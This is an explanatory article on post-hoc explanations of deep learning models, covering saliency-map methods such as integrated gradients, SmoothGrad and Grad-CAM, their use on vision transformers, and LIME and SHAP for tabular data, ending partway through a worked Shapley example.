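# Post-hoc explanation of deep learning models with saliency maps and SHAP values

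## What an explanation added after training is meant to do

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's prediction that a separate procedure produces after training, without changing the model. Two well-known kinds are saliency maps and SHAP values. A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that shows how much each pixel contributed to the output. SHAP values similarly show how much each column in a row of tabular data contributed. People use these tools on deep learning models because such models give an answer, such as a diagnosis or a credit score, without reasons a person could follow. In the *Introduction* to the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar dates the field's rapid growth to around 2015.

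A trained network is a mathematical function that takes in a list of numbers, called features, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image or the entries in one row of a table. The first layer multiplies the features by fitted numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple bent or curved function. Each later layer does the same to the results of the layer before it, and the last layer outputs, for example, a probability of pneumonia. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs agree well with the known answers for a large set of examples. Nobody sets the weights by hand or assigns a meaning to any single weight.

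A network's weights explain very little on their own, even though anyone who has the model's file can print them all. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, and if each of them feeds 1,000 units in the first layer, that layer alone has ten million weights. The effect of any one weight on the output depends on the others, because a weight in the fifth layer, for example, multiplies an unnamed mixture of many pixels. Molnar's chapter *Methods Overview* says a single prediction can involve up to millions of multiplications and concludes that people have no chance of following them exactly. A network is a black box in the sense that a person can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other.

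The alternative is an interpretable model, built so that a person can follow how it reaches its output. Examples include a decision tree with a handful of branches and a linear formula with a few terms. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, describe such models as having explicit decision logic and "human-scale complexity". The second condition matters because the type of model doesn't by itself determine whether a person can follow it. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, suggests a strict test of whether a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A linear model with thousands of terms and a very deep decision tree both fail that test, and a compact neural network might do better than either.

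An explanation can be local, covering one prediction, or global, describing how the model behaves on average over a dataset. One common global method shuffles the values in a single column and measures how much the model's error grows. Saliency maps and SHAP values are local, although analysts often combine SHAP values from many rows to get a global picture. A column that has little effect on average across a bank's customers may still decide one application, so a rejected applicant needs a local explanation. But a local explanation may not apply to similar inputs. Lipton points out that moving a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map, whereas the coefficients of a linear model hold for every input.

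### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused properties of an explanation: faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model computes, and plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to a person. Their example is a system in which a second component, trained on justifications that people wrote, writes a sentence to justify each decision. The sentences will probably read well, but nothing guarantees that they describe the computation. Similarly, if a model classifies a photo of an animal by its background, a heatmap centred on the animal will still look right to almost anyone.

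Jacovi and Goldberg call it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. Lipton had already warned that people might, deliberately or not, tune explanations to be believable but misleading. He compared this to university admissions, where terms like "leadership" and "originality" have often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

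Common tests of an explanation's faithfulness can disagree. Suppose a model approves anyone who has either a high income or large savings, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only income passes the sufficiency test, because the model still approves the application when income is all it receives. The same explanation fails the comprehensiveness test, because the model also approves the application when income is deleted. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view neither test is wrong. Whether an explanation is accurate depends on what it is supposed to assert about the model, and the right choice of assertion depends on how the explanation will be used. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the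 test is named.

### Why people explain a finished model

Developers want to find faults that accuracy figures hide. Molnar's *Introduction* describes a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and a whale detector that relied on artefacts in the audio files. Neither flaw lowered performance on the test data, so more testing on similar data would not have exposed it. Many faults are more ordinary, such as the swapped target classes and data processing mistakes that Molnar mentions in *Goals of Interpretability*, another chapter of the textbook. He also gives an example of an explanation helping to improve a model. In a competition to forecast water supply, a ranking of features put mountain snow at the top, which prompted a search for better snow data and led to a better model.

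However, explanations can mislead developers who use them to find a model's faults. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that when an explanation looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. A developer who wrongly blames the model may try to repair one that was sound. A faulty method can also hide a real defect in the model by producing an explanation that looks reasonable.

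Trust is a vaguer motive, and Lipton distinguishes several meanings. If trust means confidence that the model performs well, measuring its accuracy should be enough, and explanations would serve no purpose. Trust could also mean confidence that the model will still perform well when conditions change, confidence that its mistakes fall on cases people would also get wrong, or simply feeling at ease with it. The clearest practical version comes from Shanklin and colleagues, who describe a clinician using an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. An unfaithful explanation would then lead the clinician to rely on the model for the wrong reasons, so more trust is a benefit only when the explanation is faithful.

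Some institutions must by law give reasons for their decisions. In the United States, a lender that turns down an applicant has to state the "principal reasons", a requirement dating from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the official interpretation, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored. Shanklin and colleagues read this as a requirement for faithfulness. In 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator issued guidance applying the duty to complex algorithms. It withdrew the guidance in 2025, but the duty still stands.

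The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that a company responsible for an automated credit check must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm alone does not meet this requirement. The case concerned an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had refused a contract of €10 a month because of such a check.

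Scientists and businesses instead want to learn about the world from what the model has learned. A phone company that can predict which customers will leave also wants to know why, since a voucher won't keep someone who is leaving because they are tired of its emails. But an explanation describes only the model. Molnar gives the example of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Hospitals had treated those patients earlier and more aggressively, so fewer of them died. An explanation showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have been faithful to the model, but a reader who concluded that asthma itself protects patients would have been wrong.

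Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, turn this into a general argument. Reliability checks compare the model's predictions with real outcomes, and faithfulness checks compare the explanation with the model. Neither examines the causes or mechanisms at work in the world, so even perfect results on both would not show that the model reaches its answers the way nature does. Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided that theory, experiments or other outside evidence back them up. That seems the right standard for this motive, and it is much weaker than "insight into the data".

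Finally, people explain a model because they want to keep it. Many data scientists and statisticians told Molnar that they used simpler models partly because they could not persuade their boss to accept a black box. A post-hoc explanation offers a way to address that objection without losing predictive performance, because it leaves the model unchanged. Engineers can also replace the model and keep the same explanation method, if the method needs only inputs and outputs. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that nobody knows how to build interpretable equivalents of many of the most modern models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects this approach when the stakes are high, because an interpretable model provides its own faithful explanation.

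### Dividing a prediction among its features

Saliency maps and SHAP values are both attributions, which give each feature a score for its part in one prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution for a model F and an input x with n features as a list of numbers a₁, …, aₙ, where aᵢ is the contribution of feature i to F(x), relative to a second input x′ called the baseline.

The baseline stands for a feature being absent. It is needed because blame and credit are comparative: to say that something caused an outcome is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. A network has no setting for "no pixel here", so the analyst must pick some stand-in value. For images the usual choice is an all-black picture, on which the network's score should be close to zero. For tables the baseline is often a set of real rows, also called background data. Many methods then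 aim for completeness, the property that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction:

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

A simple example is the linear model f = 2a + 3b, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 2). The prediction is 8 and the baseline prediction is 0. Feature a moved from 0 to 1 at a rate of 2, so it contributed 2. Feature b moved from 0 to 2 at a rate of 3, so it contributed 6. The contributions sum to 8, as completeness requires. With a baseline of (1, 1) instead, a would contribute 0 and b would contribute 3, for a total of 3. Feature a's share of the total falls from a quarter to zero, although the model and the input are the same. Even for a linear model, then, readers need to know the baseline to interpret an attribution.

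Once the baseline is fixed, the scores in the linear case are settled. Raising a from 0 to 1 adds 2 whether b is 0 or 2, so the order in which the features change doesn't matter. The slope is also the same everywhere, so small and large steps give the same rate. Completeness alone would not determine the scores, because it is one equation with as many unknowns as there are features, and scores of 8 and 0 would also satisfy it. The model's linear form supplies the remaining constraints, and Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* stresses that the simple calculation works only because of it.

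Interactions between features take away the first of these advantages. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. If x₁ changes first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so the whole increase appears to come from x₂. If x₂ changes first, the increase appears to come from x₁. SHAP values are based on averaging over both orders, which gives each feature one half. Another method, integrated gradients, moves both features together along a straight line from the baseline. On that path x₁ is always the smaller number, so it receives the full 1 and x₂ receives 0. Both results satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

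How an explanation divides a joint effect can matter to a credit applicant. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a credit model in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the risk score by 4 only when they occur together. Late payments independently add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley-style division splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a letter with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Correcting either of those would lower the score by less than the 4 points gained from correcting either credit history or credit use. If the entry for credit use were wrong, the letter would not prompt the applicant to check it.

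When a model's response to a feature bends, the slope at a point and the change from a baseline can give different attributions. Consider a model with one feature whose output climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a method based on the slope gives the feature no credit, while a comparison with the baseline of 0 gives it a credit of 1. Both results are correct, because a small change to x would now make no difference, but x still accounts for the whole rise from the baseline. Deep networks contain many bends and interactions, so every attribution method needs its own rule for assigning credit in cases that don't arise in a linear model.

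### What the evidence has to settle

An explanation can fail in different ways, which need different tests. The most basic requirement is faithfulness, meaning that the explanation matches the model. Researchers can check this with proofs or experiments on the model, without asking people to judge the heatmap. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but not sufficient, because a correct explanation can be too coarse to be useful.

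An explanation might also be correct without addressing the user's question. A rejected borrower typically wants to know what to change, but Molnar's *Shapley Values* cautions that a positive score for a feature does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction. Each use therefore requires checking whether the explanation shows what that user wants to know, such as which cue the model relied on or what would have reversed the decision.

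A faithful, relevant explanation could still fail to improve people's decisions. A study can test this by measuring whether developers who have the explanation find more faults than those who don't, and whether doctors who have it overrule the model in the right cases more often than doctors who see only the prediction.

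## How saliency maps are computed for image models

An image classifier computes one score for each class, such as "cat" or "dog", and predicts the class with the highest score. A saliency map explains one of these scores for one image, so a photo of a cat beside a dog can have one map for "cat" and another for "dog". In the formulas below, x is the image, xᵢ is one of its pixel values and F(x) is the score of the class being explained.

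Researchers developed the main methods between 2013 and 2017, mostly for convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers showing where and how strongly the filter responded. Later layers apply new filters to the previous layer's maps. Between layers, most of these networks apply ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

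### Slopes and hidden patches

In a linear model, the weight on a pixel shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network has no such weights, but close to any given image a linear formula approximates it, and the slopes of that formula can play the same part. This is the idea of the plain gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied to a network trained on 1.2 million photos:

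wᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ

The slope wᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when pixel value i changes by a tiny amount. Software finds all the slopes in a single backward pass, working from the score back to the image and multiplying the slopes of successive layers. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's weights. Each pixel of a colour image has three values (red, green and blue), and Simonyan and colleagues gave the pixel the largest of its three slopes, ignoring signs. The method needs access to the network's internals, but nobody has to mark where the object is.

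A pixel is bright on this map if a small change to it would change the score a lot. Brightness therefore measures how sensitive the score is to the pixel, which differs from how much the pixel contributes to the score. The maps also tend to look speckled, with bright dots scattered over the background. Much of the later work aimed to address one of these problems.

Occlusion starts from a more direct question: how much lower would the score be without this part of the image? Zeiler and Fergus introduced it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), a few weeks before the plain gradient paper. An analyst covers one patch of the image with a grey square, runs the network again and records the drop in the score:

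a(patch) = F(x) − F(x with the patch covered)

The analyst then moves the square in fixed steps, from left to right and top to bottom, and the drops at each position form a heatmap. Occlusion needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on a model that someone else runs behind a web service. But it is slow, because each position of the square requires another run. With steps of 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 196 runs, and finer steps take many more. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 11 seconds per image for occlusion and about 0.03 seconds for the plain gradient.

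The grey square is a baseline, and filling the patch differently can change the map. Some researchers have used random pixels instead. Hiding one patch at a time also misses redundant evidence. If either of two patches would be enough for the network to recognise the cat, covering one leaves the score unchanged, so the map marks neither as important. RISE, a later method, reduces this problem by applying thousands of random masks that each hide many places at once. It then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the score high.

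### Saturation and the choice of baseline

The flattening function from the previous section, F(x) = min(x, 1), has a gradient of 0 at x = 2 even though x accounts for the whole output. Researchers call this saturation. In an image model, a striped coat may already have raised the "tiger cat" score as far as stripes can. Slightly stronger stripes would then make no difference to the score, so the coat would stay dark on the map.

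One simple adjustment is to multiply each slope by the pixel's value:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

This product, called gradient times input, is closer to a measure of each pixel's contribution than of the score's sensitivity to it. In a linear model with weights wᵢ, the product wᵢxᵢ is exactly what pixel i adds to the score. It requires no more computation than the plain gradient and the same access to the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a way to address saturation, but it doesn't help in the example above, where the slope is zero and the product is therefore 2 × 0 = 0.

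Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues from the previous section, deals with saturation by collecting slopes along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the image x:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. With a black baseline, the points in between are dimmed copies of the photo that gradually brighten. The integral is the average slope along this path, and the factor in front is the distance that pixel i travels. For min(x, 1) with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average slope is therefore ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals F(2) − F(0). Other baselines give other answers:

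| Baseline x′ | Average slope on the path to 2 | Attribution | F(2) − F(x′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2/3 | 3 × 2/3 = 2 | 1 − (−1) = 2 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 2 × 1/2 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Every row satisfies completeness. The last row shows that integrated gradients overcomes saturation only if the baseline lies outside the flat region. A baseline of 1 would give the same zero as the plain gradient.

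In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

aᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), for k = 1, …, m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true value. Because of completeness, an analyst can check the approximation by comparing the total of the attributions with F(x) − F(x′), and use more points if the two are far apart. With a single point (m = 1) and a baseline of zero, the formula reduces to gradient times input.

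Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the usual black baseline for photos partly because it shows no object and tends to give maps with clean edges. A baseline needs more than a score close to zero. For example, someone could invisibly alter a photo of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero, but if that photo were the baseline, traces of the microscope could show up in the explanation of an elephant.

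A black baseline prevents black pixels from receiving any attribution. If a pixel is black in both the image and the baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero, so its attribution is zero however the network uses it. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes the same effect for maps multiplied by the image. If black has the value 0, the map for a black ball on a white background never highlights the ball, even when the classifier recognises it correctly. This is a serious limitation for a model used to examine dark moles or dark areas on a scan. A white baseline would allow attribution to the ball but not to the white background.

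*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several alternatives for the baseline, including a blurred copy of the image, the average training image (a uniform grey for the photo collection ImageNet) and an average of the results over many real images. Each gives "absent" a different meaning. Preprocessing can also obscure which baseline was used. Many networks receive images from which the average colour has already been subtracted, so an all-zero input is grey rather than black. A map labelled "zero baseline" is therefore ambiguous unless its maker also states how the image was preprocessed.

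### Averaging away the speckle

Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations for the speckle in gradient maps. The scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision, in which case the maps would be accurate. Or the slopes might vary sharply over tiny distances, so that the slope at any single point means little. To illustrate the second possibility, they moved an image a short way towards a slightly noisy copy. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image in between correctly, but the slopes for one pixel changed a great deal.

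Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes a gradient map, repeats this n times and averages the maps:

M(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ ∂F/∂x (x + noiseₖ), for k = 1, …, n

For SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range between the image's darkest and brightest values. They saw little further change beyond about 50 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad works with integrated gradients or any other gradient-based map, and it needs the same access to the model as the method it smooths.

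SmoothGrad's inventors chose these settings by looking at the maps, since they had no correct answer to compare them with. A cleaner map is more plausible but not necessarily more faithful. Sarpong and Commey show that the average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the score function, in which F at each point is replaced by its average over noisy neighbours. SmoothGrad therefore explains a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction. Some programs drop the gradients' signs before averaging, and the resulting map is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

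The noise SmoothGrad adds also creates some speckle. Pixel values have limits, so adding noise to a nearly white pixel often produces a value brighter than white, which no real image contains. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), these out-of-range values leave an "inherent noise" in almost every SmoothGrad map, up to 12.6% in a simple experiment.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Guided backpropagation produces much sharper maps by changing how signals travel back through the ReLU functions. It grew out of the deconvnet, another method in Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 paper, which runs the network in reverse to show which parts of an image activated a particular unit. Max-pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and the deconvnet relies on the recorded positions of those values to run in reverse. Springenberg and colleagues built a network without such layers,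 found that the deconvnet did not always work well on it, and proposed guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014).

The three backward passes differ only in what they do at a ReLU. The plain gradient blocks the signal if the number that entered the ReLU on the way forward was negative. The deconvnet ignores the forward number and blocks negative signals on the way back. Guided backpropagation applies both rules:

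| Number entering the ReLU on the way forward | Signal arriving on the way back | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel appears on the map only if some path connects it to the output only through active units and positive slopes. Most pixels have no such path, so most of the map is blank and the rest looks crisp. The map is meant to show which pixels support the presence of patterns that raise the output.

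Guided backpropagation produces sharp maps, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that it cannot identify pixels that count against a class. The altered signal is also no longer the slope of the score, so the linear approximation that justified the plain gradient doesn't apply to it. For a photo of a cat and a dog, the cat map and the dog map are nearly identical. Adebayo and colleagues found that the map hardly changes when random numbers replace the network's weights.

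Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, replaces slopes altogether. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015, and like integrated gradients it aims to measure a pixel's overall contribution rather than the effect of a tiny change. The procedure starts with the class score, treats it as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it back one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they supplied:

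Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢ × wᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is the output of unit i in the previous layer, and wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to unit j. Suppose a unit has relevance 4 and two inputs that contributed 6 and 2. The inputs receive three quarters and one quarter of the relevance, which is 3 and 1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' relevances sum to the class score.

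This rule becomes unstable when inputs cancel out. If the two inputs had supplied 6 and −5, their sum would be 1 and the shares would be 24 and −20, far larger in magnitude than the 4 being divided. The ε-rule therefore adds a small number to the denominator, and the γ-rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. Analysts often use different rules in different layers, so "LRP" on its own doesn't fully specify a method. LRP requires access to every layer and a suitable rule for each kind of operation in the network.

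In ReLU networks without bias terms, LRP's ε-rule gives the same result as gradient times input, apart from the effect of the small stabilising number. For these networks, the ε-rule therefore has no advantage over the simpler calculation.

### Coarse maps from deep layers

Grad-CAM was a response to the problem that maps such as guided backpropagation don't distinguish between classes. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, looked at the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. The filters there tend to respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects, while their activation maps still show roughly where those things are. The method asks which places in this layer support the class, and has three steps. First it calculates the slope of the class score with respect to every entry of every activation map Aₖ. It then averages the slopes within each map, which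 gives one weight per map:

wₖ = average over all positions (i, j) of ∂F/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Finally it adds up the maps with these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ wₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

For example, a cat map might combine two filters, one that responds to whiskers and has a weight of 0.5, and one that responds to floppy ears and has a weight of −1. Where their activations are 4 and 1, the total is 2 − 1 = 1 and the map is bright. Where they are 4 and 3, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, which the final step sets to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues added this step because places with negative totals probably belong to other classes. A dark area could therefore be irrelevant to the cat score or evidence against it.

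An earlier method, class activation mapping (CAM), made similar maps but worked only on networks that averaged their last activation maps and computed the class scores directly from those averages. To use it on other networks, developers had to replace the final layers and retrain the model, which in one comparison raised the classification error rate by about three percentage points. Grad-CAM leaves the network unchanged because it calculates the weights for the activation maps from gradients. It needs the chosen layer's activations and gradients.

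Grad-CAM maps are coarse because their resolution is that of the last convolutional layer, which had a grid of only 14 by 14 positions in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Enlarged to the size of the photo, such a map can locate a cat but can't show whether the network relied on its stripes. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map. The fine lines come entirely from guided backpropagation, so the combined map also has that method's weaknesses.

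Averaging the slopes can also remove a filter from the explanation even though the score depends on it. For example, if a filter's slopes are +1 across the left half of the image and −1 across the right half, its weight is zero. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant, HiResCAM, that avoids this by multiplying slopes and activations position by position before adding up the products.

### How drawing a map changes what a viewer sees

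All these methods output numbers, which must be converted into colours for display, and this conversion can discard their signs. Smilkov and colleagues found that ignoring the signs gave clearer maps for ordinary photos. They suggested this was because a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, although both are equally good evidence of a ball. The sign is informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard dataset.

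The sign of an attribution can matter in medicine too. Sundararajan and colleagues explained a network that grades diabetic eye disease, using green for positive attributions and red for negative ones. The rims of the lesions were green and their interiors were red, which suggested that the network focused on the boundaries. Without signs, the rims and interiors would both look important. Signs also matter when combining colour channels. If a pixel scores 5 in the red channel and −5 in the green channel, taking the largest absolute value gives 5, but adding the scores gives 0.

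The colour scale also has a large effect on how a map looks. A few pixels often have far higher scores than the rest, and if the scale stretches to fit them, the rest of the map looks almost black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap scores at the 99th percentile. Many programs also rescale each map so that its highest score is 1. Even a map with weak scores then has a bright spot, and equally bright patches in two maps may represent very different contributions. Rescaling also hides completeness, because the displayed values no longer add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the image and the baseline.

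The colours in saliency maps have no fixed meaning. In one figure by Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks high scores in the Grad-CAM panels, but blue marks evidence for the class in the occlusion panels, so a reader who missed the caption would read the occlusion panels backwards.

Combining a saliency map with the photo can make the explanation look more precise than it is. Some programs lay a semi-transparent heatmap over the image, and others multiply the scores by the pixel values or use them to dim the photo. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a sharp black-and-white edge in a photo can create an edge in the multiplied map even if the scores have none. Adebayo and colleagues saw a related effect when they gradually randomised a network's weights. The outline of a bird remained visible in its integrated gradients maps, and the ranking of pixels by unsigned score stayed similar, but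 the ranking by signed score stopped correlating with the original almost immediately. Someone comparing only the unsigned maps could have concluded that the explanation had barely changed.

Smoothing makes a map look better without adding information. Enlarging a Grad-CAM grid produces soft, rounded blobs. Interpolation determines their shape between grid points, even when they seem to follow the object.

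### Vision transformers

Since 2020, many image models have been vision transformers rather than convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. One common version, ViT-B/16, divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 patches. The original design also adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. After the last layer, the model computes the class scores from the class token.

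The gradient methods and occlusion carry over directly, because they need only slopes or outputs. To adapt Grad-CAM, an analyst sets the class token aside, arranges the patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid matching their places in the image, and treats each entry in the tokens' lists as an activation map. The usual formula then applies. The scores are computed from only the class token after the last layer, so the patch tokens leaving that layer have zero slopes and would produce a blank map. Nishankar and colleagues therefore took the tokens as they entered the last layer, where attention can still pass their information to the class token. These choices affect the results. The same team's measure of Grad-CAM's instability on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27 with a different program and choice of layer.

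Attention rollout uses the attention weights themselves. A table A_L records how much each token draws from every other token in layer L, averaged over the several attention patterns that the layer computes in parallel. Each token also keeps a direct copy of its previous content, which the method represents with the identity matrix I, a table in which every token draws only on itself. Rollout gives the two routes equal weight and multiplies the layers together:

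R_L = ½ (A_L + I) × R_(L−1), starting from R₀ = I

The class token's row in the final table becomes the map. Suppose that in the first layer the class token attends only to itself and patch p attends only to patch q, and that in the second layer the class token attends only to p. After the first layer, p is half p and half q. After the second, the class token is half itself and half p, so its shares are ½ for itself, ¼ for p and ¼ for q. Patch q gets a share even though the class token never attended to it directly.

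Rollout estimates how information from the patches could have reached the class token. It uses the attention tables but no gradients or class score, so the cat and dog classes get the same map. It also leaves out everything the network does with the information after mixing it. Sarpong and Commey cite work showing that quite different attention patterns can lead to almost the same prediction, which is another reason not to read attention weights as contributions.

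AttnLRP extends relevance propagation to transformers. An attention layer multiplies its weights by the content of the tokens, and ordinary LRP has no satisfactory rule for such products. AttnLRP divides the relevance equally between the two factors. It then uses a local linear approximation to pass relevance through softmax, the function that converts raw attention scores into weights that sum to one. Unlike rollout, AttnLRP starts from a particular class score, so it can give each class its own map.

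Rollout and AttnLRP don't apply to many newer transformer designs. Of the seven transformers that Nishankar and colleagues examined, only ViT-B/16 has the class token and the full table of attention between patches that rollout requires. Swin, for instance, computes attention within small windows, and EfficientViT replaces softmax with a linear formula that takes less computation. The published AttnLRP rules don't cover these mechanisms. The software could have applied generic rules instead, but Nishankar and colleagues left those results blank because the numbers would have come from a different method under the same name.

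Grad-CAM runs on the newer designs because their last layers still produce a spatial grid. For several of them the grid is only 7 by 7, so each position covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels and the enlarged map has visible blocks. The blocks only reflect the size of the grid, though they can look like a pattern in what the network attends to. On EfficientViT, the bright area often missed the object entirely. Grad-CAM assumes that each grid position represents its own part of the image, and Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention breaks this assumption by spreading information too evenly across the grid.

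## How SHAP values are computed for tabular models

The columns of a table usually have names, such as income, debt and age, so an explanation can list a score for each one. SHAP is the best-known way to calculate these scores. It builds on an earlier method, LIME, which explains a black-box model by fitting a simple model to its outputs near one input.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Like the plain gradient, LIME relies on the model being roughly linear near a single input.

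LIME first describes the input with a set of on/off switches. For a text, each switch says whether a word is present. For a table, a switch can say whether a column keeps the row's own value or takes a reference value. LIME then creates thousands of variants by turning random switches off, runs the black box on each variant, and fits a linear formula g to the outputs by minimising

Σ_z π(z) × (F(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

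Here z is a variant, F(z) is the black box's output for it, and D(x, z) is its distance from the original input x. The weight π(z) shrinks as this distance grows, and the width σ sets how quickly. LIME also limits g to a few terms so that a person can read its coefficients, which are the explanation.

If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear formula will describe it faithfully. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well g fits the variants and showing that figure to the user. The switches also limit what an explanation can express. For example, a model that labels sepia photos "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, and switching patches on and off cannot show that. Finally, someone has to choose the distance measure, the width and the number of terms, and no principle determines these choices.

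### The Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation and four other methods all produce explanations of the same form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_d z_d

In this formula, zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is the baseline prediction, and φᵢ is the score of feature i. Lundberg and Lee chose the scores using a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. They named the result SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. Sarpong and Commey trace the idea of explaining single predictions this way to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who also proposed a sampling method for estimating the scores.

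Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate Shapley's rule with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees come to work. If the profit for every possible group is known, each employee's share is the average amount by which profit rises when that person joins the others, taken over every order in which the staff could arrive. To explain a model, the features take the place of the employees, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i among d features is

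φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. |S| is the number of features in S, and d! = d × (d − 1) × … × 1 is the number of ways to order the d features. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features, that fraction is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each of the two sets with one feature, and 1/3 for the set with both other features. The second bracket is the change in the expected prediction when feature i becomes known.

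Suppose a bank's model scores loan applications using income and debt, and a higher score is better. For one applicant, the expected score is 0.2 with nothing known, 0.5 with only income known, 0.3 with only debt known and 0.8 with both known. Two features have two possible orders:

| Order | Change when income becomes known | Change when debt becomes known |
|---|---|---|
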